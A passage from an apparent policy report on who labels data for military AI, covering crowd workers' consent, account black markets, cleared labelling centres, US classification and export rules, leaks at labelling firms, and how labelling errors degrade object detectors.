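Other annotators have guessed at the purpose of their work from the images. *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (Miceli, 2024) describes a labelling company in Sofia, Bulgaria, that recruited from a refugee camp. Miceli, a sociologist, met a 21-year-old Syrian whom she calls Fatma there in 2019. Fatma was dividing satellite images into regions and marking every pixel as tree, bush, car, person, road or building. She thought the buildings and vehicles looked like those in Syria, and said she hoped the work was not for weapons.

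Her manager said that the company refused requests related to warfare, and that the client made automatic piloting systems for air transport. The client's website also described such systems, but it listed drones, including surveillance drones, among the technology's uses. The manager may have been honest. A label for "road" or "car" is equally useful in a civilian product and a military one, so a supplier that wants to refuse military work has to know about the client's other customers.

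Krystal Kauffman, an American, took up gig work on Amazon's crowd platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2015 while recovering from health problems. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls enjoying tasks from a requester called GeoHIVE, which asked workers to find tortoises, whales and nesting cranes in satellite and aerial pictures. Several years later, the instructions changed to marking border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and single tyre tracks as examples. A set of 10 to 15 images paid 25 to 65 cents.

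Kauffman completed a few sets, then stopped and looked into the requester, GeoHIVE. It belonged to Vantor, later a partner on Sequoia, which had contracts with the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. Nothing in the task had indicated that GeoHIVE's owner worked for the US government. Kauffman did not find out who had ordered the border task.

The same secrecy can serve other governments. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* cites a 2024 investigation, also by the Bureau, which found that gig workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped build AI used to suppress dissent in Russia.

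### Why a platform may not know who is working

Crowd workers often do not know the client, and the platform may not know who is actually doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on labelling platforms, most often Outlier. Before starting work on Outlier, a new worker submits a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, provides identity and tax documents, and sets up a payment method. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in Canada or Italy is worth much more than one registered in Kenya or India.

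Someone in a rich country can pass the identity check using their real identity, let another person do the tasks, and split the pay with them. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the account's country. Platforms can recognise and block ordinary VPNs, which also hide a user's location, more easily.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested this market under false names. When they posed as a resident of Spain, a man with a Kenyan phone number contacted them, wanting to open an Outlier account in their name. He began the registration through a Spanish proxy, and the confirmation message reached the reporters' phone. They stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he prepared ten such accounts a day. The reporters also tried to buy an account for $70. The seller took the $70 and then another $30, asked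 for $50 more, and never handed over the account.

Next they advertised for someone to work on an account for 40 per cent of its earnings. Six people in Kenya replied. One said that an account owner in Canada was already paying him 50 per cent. Another sent images of work he had done on an Italian account, and the address of the proxy he had used.

The investigation shows that people trade accounts openly, but it does not show how many of the workers on Outlier are impostors. The reporters never watched anyone work on a borrowed account, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. Outlier catches some impostors. A man who said he managed a team complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The company told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly say whether it can be certain that the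 person who signed up is the person doing the work.

A check at registration establishes only who opened the account. If a customer restricts its tasks to workers in the United States, the accounts will belong to people there, but the people using them may be elsewhere. The traders whom AlgorithmWatch met wanted better wages, but a foreign intelligence service could buy access in the same way. The investigation describes no such case and does not connect Outlier's accounts with military data.

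### St. Louis

Scale's government labellers work under much tighter control. The company set up its St. Louis centre to label satellite and aerial imagery and had staff there by January 2021. Scale AI's *Scale STL* says that the centre has hired more than 200 Missourians with no previous AI experience and over 50 mid-level imagery analysts, whom it helped move from the military into the technology industry. One employee in five is a veteran or has family in the military. The staff have produced 100 million annotations for the Department of Defense. These figures come from the company's own pages promoting the centre.

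Many of the recruits had been baristas, artists or nurses, according to Scale AI, and specialists with decades of imagery experience train them. More than a hundred had received security clearances by about three years after the centre opened. Since the company reported having hundreds of labelling staff, many probably had no clearance then and could label only unclassified data.

Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024), an advertisement for contract work at the centre, offered $18 to $24 an hour. Applicants had to pass a background check and be able to obtain a military identity card and a Secret clearance. For the more senior job of *Geospatial AI Trainer (Level 3)*, Scale AI prefers candidates with an active clearance and at least three years' experience with radar and optical images. The trainer works 40 hours a week on site, mentors junior colleagues and reports recurring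 mistakes to a team leader. Scale AI's *Military Writing Specialist* offered people with at least five years in military planning, logistics or intelligence $26 an hour to write questions and answers for training language models.

Another company may employ some of the centre's workers. Scale AI's *Help Desk Contributor* (2026) advertises a customer-support job there, with extra pay for those who receive a clearance and move to a secure site. It requires applicants to be in good standing "with your employer", which suggests that the employer is not Scale. A buyer who wants to know who vetted and trained an annotator may therefore need to ask about staffing firms as well as Scale.

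Scale says it has promoted over two-thirds of the centre's workforce beyond their first jobs. If so, the centre keeps people long enough to learn what a particular vehicle looks like from above, which a crowd platform cannot count on because its workers keep changing. The centre was still operating in October 2026, a year after Scale lost the Sequoia competition. That month, Scale AI's *Scale Expands Its Commitment to AI Literacy* named AJ Segal as the centre's head.

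### Enabled Intelligence

Enabled Intelligence employs only US citizens. Its *Enabled's expert team and innovative AI tools* says the firm uses no foreign contractors and has secure rooms where staff can work at the Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) level, where the US government keeps much of its intelligence.

The firm deliberately recruits neurodivergent people, a term that covers conditions such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They made up 60 per cent of its more than 130 employees in November 2025, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. Peter Kant, the chief executive, argues that they are often unusually good at recognising patterns and concentrating on repetitive detail. They also have trouble finding jobs elsewhere. In 2022 Bloomberg profiled a 25-year-old annotator whose last job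 was bagging frozen groceries and who now outlined Russian bombers in satellite images. Pay then started at $20 an hour, with health insurance and paid leave.

Applicants do not need a degree. They usually take an online labelling test and then attend a boot camp (Wyman, *AI startup seeks neurodiverse workforce in downtown St. Louis*, 2025). The camp lasts about a week and covers how AI uses labels, the basics of imagery analysis and then the labelling of satellite images, according to WTOP's *Melwood and Enabled Intelligence offer geospatial data labeling boot camps* (2024), an article sponsored by the charity that helps to run the camp. ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence Plans to Hire and Train 100 Neurodiverse AI Data Analysts* (2024) says graduates have the opportunity to obtain a TS/SCI clearance. The company adapts the job to its staff, with quiet rooms, flexible hours and weekly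 access to an occupational coach (Axios, *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge*, 2024).

The Sequoia award strained this system. Kant told the Observer that the workforce doubled in the last week of October 2025 and doubled again by early November. If the 130 figure includes the new staff, the company had about 33 people before the award, and three-quarters of its workforce had been there for a few weeks at most. If it does not, the company would have grown to more than 500 people, which is hard to reconcile with the 150 employees it had in Virginia a year later. NGA had hired a firm with a five-year record, but most of the people who would do the work were probably new to the firm.

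Enabled Intelligence guarantees that at least 95 per cent of its labels are accurate. No comparable public promise covers the crowd cases described above. The guarantee still gives little assurance about rare objects. In the running example of a million labels, it allows 50,000 errors, and only 200 of the objects are missile launchers, so the company could mislabel every launcher and still meet it.

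### Weighing foreign labour

Language is the best reason to hire annotators abroad. Engineers call Somali a "low-resource" language, meaning that there is too little existing text and speech to train a model well. The manager of Appen's Somali teams recalled that the language had several dialects and unsettled spelling, and that the only usable dictionary translated from Italian. A week's training cannot prepare someone who doesn't speak Somali to transcribe it. The United States has Somali-speaking citizens, but an agency would need enough of them who speak the right dialects, want the work and can pass the vetting. The case for hiring abroad is much weaker for images. Local knowledge can help, as when Fatma recognised familiar buildings, but Scale and Enabled Intelligence have taught beginners to label satellite photographs.

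A crowd can also be far larger. Appen has a million workers, while the workforce in St. Louis numbers a few hundred. Size matters most when a customer needs many labels quickly, since Enabled Intelligence had to recruit and train people before it could expand.

The savings depend on how many labels an agency needs. Scale's figures imply that each annotator in St. Louis makes about 400 labels a working day, if some 250 people made 100 million over four years. At that rate, the million objects in the running example would take 20,000 hours to label. Wages would come to $400,000 at $20 an hour, or $20,000 at the $1 an hour that The Intercept gives as the lowest pay on crowd platforms. An agency could have five crowd workers label every object for a quarter of the American wage bill. A defence programme may not care much about saving a few hundred thousand dollars on one dataset. But for 25 million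 labels a year, Scale's average, wages would be $10 million at the American rate and $500,000 at the crowd rate, a large difference beside the $24 million price of Maven's bridge year. Management, checking and software would add to both totals.

An agency cannot give classified data to foreign crowd workers, so labelling abroad is an option mainly for unclassified data and for commercial products that governments later buy. Cox (2025) reports in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* that Flock, a company with cameras in thousands of American communities, had workers in the Philippines review and classify its footage. The public learned of this because Flock accidentally exposed its training materials and a panel that tracked the annotators' work.

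The main security objection is that customers know little about crowd workers. A platform checks an identity document, but people can get round that by buying someone else's account. A clearance investigation, by contrast, examines a person's history, finances and foreign contacts, and the government can withdraw the clearance later.

Coercion is harder to assess. A government can threaten or reward people who live on its territory, and their relatives, in ways that no American employer can prevent. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, for instance, requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. An annotator under such pressure might copy images, change labels or report which objects the client wants to find. None of the cases in this section involves a government pressuring an annotator. The secrecy of crowd work makes a particular military task harder for a foreign intelligence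 service to find, but it also leaves workers with no reason to be on their guard.

Consent is first a moral question, because someone who fled the war in Somalia might not want to help one of the armed forces fighting there. The conflict monitoring group Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 93 and 170 civilians in Somalia since 2007. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labellers Association, has asked companies to disclose the client and the purpose of the work.

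Military customers have a real reason to refuse, because a schema is sensitive, and more so with the client's name attached. Kauffman accepts that some work has to stay secret and proposes that platforms add a box for people who do not want to work on weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask workers which devices they own and what music they like, and use the answers to assign tasks. The box would protect many workers without naming any client. But it would work only if platforms knew what the labels were for, which the Bulgarian company could not fully know and Appen's managers often did not. A hostile worker would also know to leave the box empty to be considered for military tasks.

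Consent also affects the reliability of the work, although the known reactions have been mild. Kauffman stopped taking the tasks, and Google's employees protested or resigned. None of these accounts describes an annotator sabotaging labels in anger. Still, a client that hides its identity risks having its workers discover it halfway through a project and leave.

### Does citizenship predict good labels or loyalty?

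The public evidence about the closed workforce does not show that citizens label better. Kant told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that neurodivergent employees outperform others, but Wyman's report gives no figures, and the claim is about neurodivergence, not citizenship. ANC Group (2021), a contractor proposing a labelling pilot to Sandia National Laboratories, said neurodivergent staff would stay longer, which would reduce the cost of replacing and retraining people. Both companies were selling a service. Their claims may be right, but they compare groups of workers without separating the effects of training, pay and supervision.

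Those effects could easily account for any difference. A labeller in St. Louis earns an hourly wage, has an experienced colleague nearby and may do the same kind of work for years, whereas a crowd worker is often paid by the task and cannot ask anyone what the client wants. A fair test would give citizens and foreigners the same images, instructions, training and pay, and have experts score the labels without knowing who made them. Until someone does that, an agency that gets better labels from St. Louis cannot attribute the improvement to citizenship. A native speaker in Kenya would probably label Somali speech better than most Americans.

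Loyalty is even harder to measure. US clearances normally require citizenship, so nearly everyone with access to classified data is a citizen, and so are nearly all the insiders who have betrayed it. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both cleared Americans, sold secrets to Moscow. Their cases show that citizenship does not guarantee loyalty, but not whether foreigners with the same access would have been more or less trustworthy.

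Vetting has had its own failures. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), one speaker said the old clearance system dated from the 1940s and 1950s, relied on periodic reinvestigations done mostly on paper and in person, and let a lot of mistakes through. A 2014 breach at the government's personnel office then nearly brought the system down, and the government has been reforming it since.

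The better argument for the closed workforce is that it gives more control. The employer knows who is doing the work, investigators have checked that person's background, and American courts can punish a leak. This argument does not depend on how loyal citizens are. The controls also come more from the clearance and the workplace than from citizenship itself, so the client gets almost none of them when an American labels for a crowd platform at home, as Kauffman did.

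## What labelling work exposes and who is allowed to see it

The control an agency needs over its annotators depends on what they could learn from the work. An annotator sees images, a list of classes and written instructions, and can sometimes infer more from them than the agency meant to share. Someone who breaks into the vendor's computers may get this material for the whole dataset, along with the finished labels and the annotators' names.

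### What an annotator or a thief could learn

An image of a place shows that somebody wanted to look at it. The file may include the coordinates and time of capture. If these are removed, someone who knows the area may still recognize a coastline or an unusual building. Twenty images of one port, taken at three-day intervals, also suggest that an agency is watching the port and checks it every three days.

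Images also reveal the quality of the sensor. Anyone who knows the true size of an object can work out how much ground one pixel covers. If a car 4.5 metres long is 15 pixels long in the image, each pixel covers 30 centimetres. Commercial satellite operators advertise that number, but for a spy satellite it is secret, and one picture can reveal it. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad on Twitter. Outside analysts estimated that it showed details about 10 centimetres across, finer than commercial satellites could capture. Amateur satellite trackers used the viewing angle and the shadows to identify the satellite that had taken it.

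An annotator can also learn from drone video how long the aircraft stays over a target and what weather blocks the camera's view. A recording of a foreign radar shows that the United States can receive its signal. If the radar's operators find out, they can change how it transmits, and the United States may lose that source of intelligence.

A schema can reveal more than any single image. One class for all trucks suggests very little, but separate classes for three versions of one missile launcher, and another for inflatable decoys, suggest that the agency is counting launchers and worries about being fooled. The rules for applying the classes can also help an opponent. xView's annotators skipped any object that was less than about a fifth visible. An opponent who found the same rule in a military schema would know that the model had few labelled examples of vehicles more than four-fifths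 hidden, and could plan its camouflage accordingly.

New labelling orders can show what a model cannot yet recognise. Developers often use active learning, sending annotators the images on which the current model is least certain. An annotator who suddenly receives hundreds of images of launchers in snow might guess that the model misses them. The agency may instead be preparing to work in a colder region, which a foreign intelligence service would also want to know.

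### How harmless pieces add up

Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal sensitive information when combined. In November 2017 the exercise app Strava published a world map of its users' routes, without their names. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that joggers' routes on the map traced the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

Vendors divide the work to limit what each annotator sees, but this only partly works. Suppose the million objects in the running example are spread over 10,000 image squares, and the 200 launchers are in 50 of those squares. An annotator who labels 100 squares chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting any particular square, and so a chance of about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 40 per cent, of seeing at least one launcher square. Someone who controls ten such accounts labels 1,000 squares and has a 10 per cent chance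 of getting any particular one. The chance of seeing at least one launcher square is then about 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99 per cent, and the average number seen is five. A man told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that he prepared ten accounts a day. If he was truthful, ten accounts are not hard to get.

A vendor can divide the work by area or by class. If each annotator labels everything in a few squares of the imagery, none of them sees much of it, but they all need the whole schema. The xView team divided the work by class and gave each annotator one general category to find. A military project that worked this way could hide most of the schema from each annotator, but the person looking for trucks would have to see every square that might contain one.

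An agency can reduce both kinds of exposure by splitting the labelling. Outside annotators draw boxes marked only "vehicle", without ever seeing the word "launcher", and cleared staff then choose the exact class. However, cleared staff must look at every large vehicle to find 200 launchers, which uses up much of the time that outsourcing was supposed to save.

Under Executive Order 13526, the US presidential order that governs classification, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the items do not reveal separately. Officials have to notice the connection themselves, which is difficult when the items are thousands of small tasks on a vendor's server.

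### Leaks at commercial labelling firms

Labelling firms have lost control of their customers' information at least twice since 2025. In June 2025, Business Insider found dozens of Scale AI's working files in Google Docs that anyone could open. The files included private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Strangers could also edit some of them. If the editable files included instructions for annotators, an outsider could have read what the client wanted and changed how the annotators labelled the data.

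That report named only commercial clients. Scale had been a Pentagon contractor for almost five years by then, but the report does not mention any military data among the exposed files. Classified material should not have been at risk, because contractors may keep it only on separate, approved systems. Unclassified instructions for a military job don't have to be kept separate unless the contract or another rule requires it. The leak is therefore stronger evidence of how Scale handled commercial clients' files than of how secure its government work was.

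Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. Attackers had put malicious code into an update of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to different AI models, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Checks on annotators would not have stopped the attackers, because they did not need to deceive one.

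Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the Mercor breach may have exposed both company data and users' data. Nolan named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described the developers' training methods as the most valuable secrets at stake.

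None of these reports mentions defence data, and their connection with defence is indirect. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, so a leak about how these companies train their models could help someone study products that the military uses. No report shows that anyone has used the Scale files or the Mercor data this way.

Mercor's workers filed at least seven class actions within weeks of the breach, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Bindley (2026), and The Next Web put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. At a defence labelling firm, a stolen personnel file would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people who see military images, possibly with their addresses and bank details. The service could use the list to choose whom to bribe or threaten, even if no images were stolen.

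### Who may see classified data

The strictest rules apply to classified information. Officials classify information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Before seeing any of it, a person must have a clearance, which usually means the government has found them eligible. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the particular information for their job.

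The last requirement is need to know. An annotator who labels radar signals has no right to look through drone video, even with a Top Secret clearance. For Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), the annotator needs further approval and has to work in a specially protected room.

Jack Teixeira's case shows what can happen when an employer does not enforce need to know. Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI, read intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his job. He posted many of them on Discord, a chat service, in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had warned him about taking notes on intelligence, but he kept his access. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Like Teixeira, annotators at cleared firms are fairly junior staff who handle a lot of intelligence. The practical defence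 is to give each annotator only the images for the current task and to record what they open.

A foreigner with scarce skills can in rare cases get a limited access authorization instead of a clearance, but it goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information. An agency short of Somali speakers therefore could not use one to have a Kenyan transcribe intercepted phone calls.

The company also needs a facility clearance, which it can seek only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for particular work. This is hard on new labelling firms, which may need a clearance to compete for the contract that would justify one. The company must be organised under US law, and its most senior managers must hold clearances.

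Officials then look for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares any foreign shareholder with 5 per cent or more, its foreign debts, and any single foreign customer that provides at least 5 per cent of its revenue. Officials impose conditions on foreign-owned companies more often than they refuse them. BAE Systems' American subsidiary, for example, works under a special security agreement, which puts US citizens approved by the government on its board and limits what the British parent may see.

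The threshold for customers offers weak protection against the conflicts of interest that worried Scale's staff in 2022. A pilot worth less than $1 million, like the one Scale planned with TikTok, would be well below 5 per cent of a large labelling firm's revenue. The review also deals with the company and its leaders, and does not establish who labels the firm's unclassified data.

### Who may see controlled but unclassified data

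Much military data is sensitive but not classified. Officials mark it as controlled unclassified information (CUI) when a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires protection. Annotators can see it without a security clearance, but they need a lawful government purpose, which a labelling contract can provide. Their employer must keep the data on computers that meet federal security standards and must have a cybersecurity certification if the contract requires one.

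The CUI label does not by itself require annotators to be US citizens. Officials can add such a limit with a further marking, such as NOFORN, which bars foreigners from seeing the material. An agency that sends CUI to a vendor without such a marking should not assume that only Americans will label it.

Export controls can limit access by nationality even when the data carries no marking. The State Department's arms-export rules, known as ITAR, cover technical data, which is roughly the information needed to design, build, operate or repair a weapon or other military equipment. The Commerce Department has similar rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending such data abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign person inside the United States. If a vendor in St. Louis lets an Indian student on a visa label images that contain technical data, that counts as an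 export to India even if the data never leaves the country.

Under US export controls, the term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and people the United States has admitted as refugees. A Somali refugee in Minneapolis could therefore transcribe export-controlled recordings, but could not normally hold a clearance before becoming a citizen.

Whether an image contains technical data depends on what it reveals. A photograph of a foreign tank normally reveals nothing about how to build or operate American equipment. Raw output from a military infrared camera might contain technical data if an engineer could use it to work out the camera's design or performance. Labelling instructions can also contain technical data when they explain how a sensor or weapon works. The vendor has to decide whether the material contains technical data before assigning the task, because showing it to a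 labeller on a screen is enough to count as an export.

### Microsoft's digital escorts and section 1692

The newest rule came out of a dispute about engineers rather than annotators. ProPublica revealed in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got round this by having supervisors in the United States, called "digital escorts", enter the commands that the foreign engineers supplied.

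The escorts were supposed to block anything harmful, but ProPublica found that they often lacked the expertise to judge what the more skilled engineers were doing. Microsoft replied that it had trained the escorts to protect sensitive data and had told the Pentagon about the programme, but senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about it. The security plan that Microsoft gave the department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China.

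ProPublica's report describes a serious vulnerability but no theft or sabotage by the engineers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened an investigation into whether any of them had compromised national security and ordered an outside audit. The Pentagon did not answer when ProPublica asked about the status of both in December 2025.

Escorting would work even less well for labelling. An escort can in principle stop an engineer's command before it reaches the system, but an annotator has to see the image to do the job, so a supervisor can't prevent the exposure. A supervisor could still catch false labels, but only if they can tell a launcher from a fuel tanker at 30 centimetres a pixel. An agency with enough people who have this skill to watch every foreign annotator could have those people do the labelling instead. The gaps in Microsoft's security plan also matter to a buyer of labels, because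 a vendor's description of its staff may leave out the people the buyer most needs to know about.

Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using engineers in China for this work. In September the Pentagon barred technology vendors from using staff based in China on its systems. Congress then wrote a broader ban into section 1692 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which President Trump signed on 18 December. The ban applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and covers direct and indirect access to the department's cloud systems.

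The cloud access restrictions in the FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost certainly cover annotation work. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, lists using a cloud system and receiving information from it among the forbidden activities. Someone who labels images stored in a Pentagon cloud does both. GovWin also reports that the restrictions apply even under a US citizen's supervision, which rules out using escorts.

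Published summaries disagree about whom the ban excludes. GovWin describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries and advises contractors to check their staff's citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations". ProPublica refers to anyone "based in" those countries in one place and to individuals "from" them in another. Some annotators would be excluded by a ban based on citizenship but not by one based on location, or the reverse.

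| Annotator | If citizenship counts | If location counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Missouri | Barred | Allowed |
| US citizen in Shanghai | Allowed | Barred |
| Kenyan citizen in Nairobi | Allowed | Allowed |

*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), an early version of the ban introduced in September, proposed barring "individuals who are not citizens of the United States or allied" countries, a wider group than the one GovWin describes. Congress often changes a provision before passing it, so the amendment cannot establish what the final law means. A contractor has to follow the enacted wording and the terms of its Pentagon contracts.

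Excluding everyone who fails either test would carry legal risk. US law forbids employers to turn away many permanent residents because of their citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. If section 1692 is about location, a firm that dismissed the Missouri annotator in the table to comply with it could be breaking the law.

Stefanik's amendment also listed "data schemas" and "performance metrics" among the information that a barred person must not get from a system. A data schema usually means the way a database is organised, but the term could reasonably cover a list of label classes stored with the images. Performance metrics would show directly which objects a model misses. The amendment was an early version, though, and its definitions have no legal force unless Congress kept them.

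### Three datasets under the rules

Suppose an agency buys satellite images of a foreign port from a commercial company and wants them labelled. Other customers can buy the same images, so they are normally neither classified nor CUI, and annotators need no clearance. They can work from home in Nairobi or Manila if the labelling contract and the image licence allow it. Export controls rarely apply, because a photograph of a port does not show how to make or use a weapon. Section 1692 applies if the annotators work inside a Pentagon cloud, but the vendor could put the images on its own servers instead.

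Sanctions would generally stop an American vendor from paying annotators in Iran or North Korea but not in China, so the agency would have to forbid the use of annotators in China in the contract. The choice of port and the list of classes are the sensitive parts of this job, and the agency can classify or control them even though the images are for sale. It might then order labels for 30 ports, including many that do not interest it, have the outside annotators mark every vessel "ship", and leave cleared staff to identify the warships.

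Uncleared annotators can label US military drone video that officials have marked CUI if they work on a government contract and use computers that meet the security standards. Much drone video is classified, and different rules apply to it. If the CUI video is in a Pentagon cloud, the rule that Microsoft tried to get around limits the work to citizens and permanent residents, and section 1692 may exclude some of the permanent residents. If the frames reveal technical data about the camera, export controls bar foreign persons from the work wherever the vendor stores the video.

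In practice, the labellers should be known employees in the United States. An ordinary crowd platform would be a poor choice even if it limited the tasks to American accounts, since people other than the account holders may be using them. Scale's staff in St. Louis who have passed a background check but have no security clearance could probably do the work. They would not need a room built for classified work, but their employer should still stop them from copying the video to a personal phone or laptop.

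Only people with a Top Secret clearance, approval for the relevant compartments and a need to know may label Top Secret signal intercepts. Almost all will be US citizens, since the limited access authorization granted to some non-citizens cannot cover this material. Labellers must work in an approved secure room, on a classified network, for a government office or a firm whose facility clearance covers Top Secret work.

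Section 1692 adds little here, because the older rules already exclude almost everyone it might cover. The agency will have more trouble finding enough eligible people, particularly if the intercepts are in a language such as Somali. If a cleared person removed the secret parts first, others could label the rest, but that person would need to understand the language to know what to remove.

### What the rules leave out

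The rules are much more detailed for classified data than for unclassified data. For unclassified data that officials have not marked as CUI, the agency depends mainly on the contract. If the contract does not cover where annotators live or whether the vendor may use subcontractors, the vendor can usually decide.

The Justice Department rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) closes a small part of this gap. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia and several other countries access to Americans' personal data in bulk or to certain data related to the government. The rule can apply when a company hires foreign staff or vendors, so it could stop an American firm from sending a large collection of identifiable faces to annotators in China. But the government-related category mostly covers location data for listed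 sensitive sites and personal data about government staff, which leaves out pictures of a foreign port. The rule also exempts work under federal contracts, so it does little to control labelling that the Pentagon orders.

Ready-made datasets are harder to control. A firm may collect and label data for years before offering it to an agency, as Appen did with its catalogue of speech recordings. The government has no contract with the firm while the annotators are working, so it cannot limit by contract who sees the data. Restrictions imposed at purchase come too late, because the annotators have already seen everything.

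Reusing data that was labelled for another customer damages secrecy less than it might seem to. Annotators who marked trucks for a mapping company learned nothing about a military customer that arrived three years later. The danger is that others have the same data. A vendor can sell one dataset many times, and xView is free to anyone. An opponent who knows which dataset an agency used can train a similar model on it and test camouflage until the model fails. The same camouflage may not fool the agency's own model, particularly if the agency has added secret data, but the opponent can run the experiment without stealing anything.

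Labelling is even harder to inspect when the military buys a finished model. An office that buys a commercial language model receives neither the ranked answers used to train it nor a list of the people who ranked them. Section 1513 of the same defence act, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers the data used to develop the AI it buys. Such a framework can require a developer to protect its data from then on, but it cannot change what the developer's annotators saw before the sale.

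## How careless labels degrade a military model

Secrecy rules do not make labels correct, and a cleared annotator in a secure room can still label a fuel tanker as a launcher. Armed forces rarely publish error rates for their own datasets, so most of the evidence on accidental mistakes comes from civilian images and from experiments in which researchers altered labels and measured the damage.

### Four kinds of mistake

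*Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of error an annotator can make when drawing boxes. The researchers introduced each kind into the labels of COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and trained a standard detector on the result. With clean labels, the detector scored 37.4 out of 100 for average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. The last column shows how much the score fell at a 20 per cent error rate.

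| Error | Example | What the model learns | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nobody boxes a launcher under trees | To treat such a launcher as background | 1.3 |
| Wrong class | A launcher gets the label "truck" | To call launchers trucks | 2.4 |
| Loose box | The box takes in the launcher's shadow | To place its own boxes badly | 2.0 |
| Invented object | A rock gets the label "launcher" | To report launchers where there are none | 0.9 |

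The separate losses add up to 6.6 points, but a detector trained on labels with all four errors at once, each at 20 per cent, lost 10.8. With each error at 40 per cent, the score fell to 1.0. The table's ranking of the errors by harm is less certain than it appears, because Ryoo and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, whereas people confuse things that look alike. *FMG-Det* (2025) also cites earlier research in which bad boxes did more damage than wrong classes.

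Missed objects seem to be the most common labelling error. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers search four well-known photograph collections again, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In one collection, COCO, the missed objects they found equalled 44 per cent of the original labels. Badly placed boxes came to 21 per cent and wrong classes to less than 1 per cent. When they counted only larger objects whose class the workers largely agreed on, missed objects fell to 7 per cent, so the original annotators had mostly overlooked small or ambiguous objects. Nearly all vehicles in satellite photographs are small. Wrong classes are probably more common in military images too, because launchers and tankers are harder to tell apart than dogs and cars.

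Loose boxes also matter more when objects are small. To decide whether a detected box matches a labelled one, testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. If an annotator leaves a margin of two pixels on every side of an object ten pixels square, the labelled box is 14 pixels square, and even a detection that fits the object exactly scores only 100/196, or 0.51. With the same margin around an object 100 pixels square, the score would be 0.92.

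Annotators may not even agree on what a tight box is. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared datasets of drones filmed with heat-sensitive cameras. Some boxes held only the drone's body, others also included its arms and blurred propellers, and a few barely overlapped the drone. An agency that combines two such datasets trains its model on conflicting labels, even if each vendor followed its own rules.

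### Why the direction of errors matters

Engineers describe wrong-class errors with a noise matrix, T. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) defines the entry T_ij as the probability that an object whose true class is i receives the label j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label. In the invented matrix below, annotators label 30 per cent of launchers as trucks and make no other mistakes.

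| True class | Labelled "launcher" | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "building" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Building | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Compare this with even noise, in which annotators mislabel the same share ε of every class and scatter the mistakes equally over the other classes. Let K be the number of classes and p_j the true probability that an object with a certain appearance belongs to class j. The probability that its label says j is

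(1 − ε)p_j + (1 − p_j)ε/(K − 1) = ε/(K − 1) + [1 − εK/(K − 1)]p_j.

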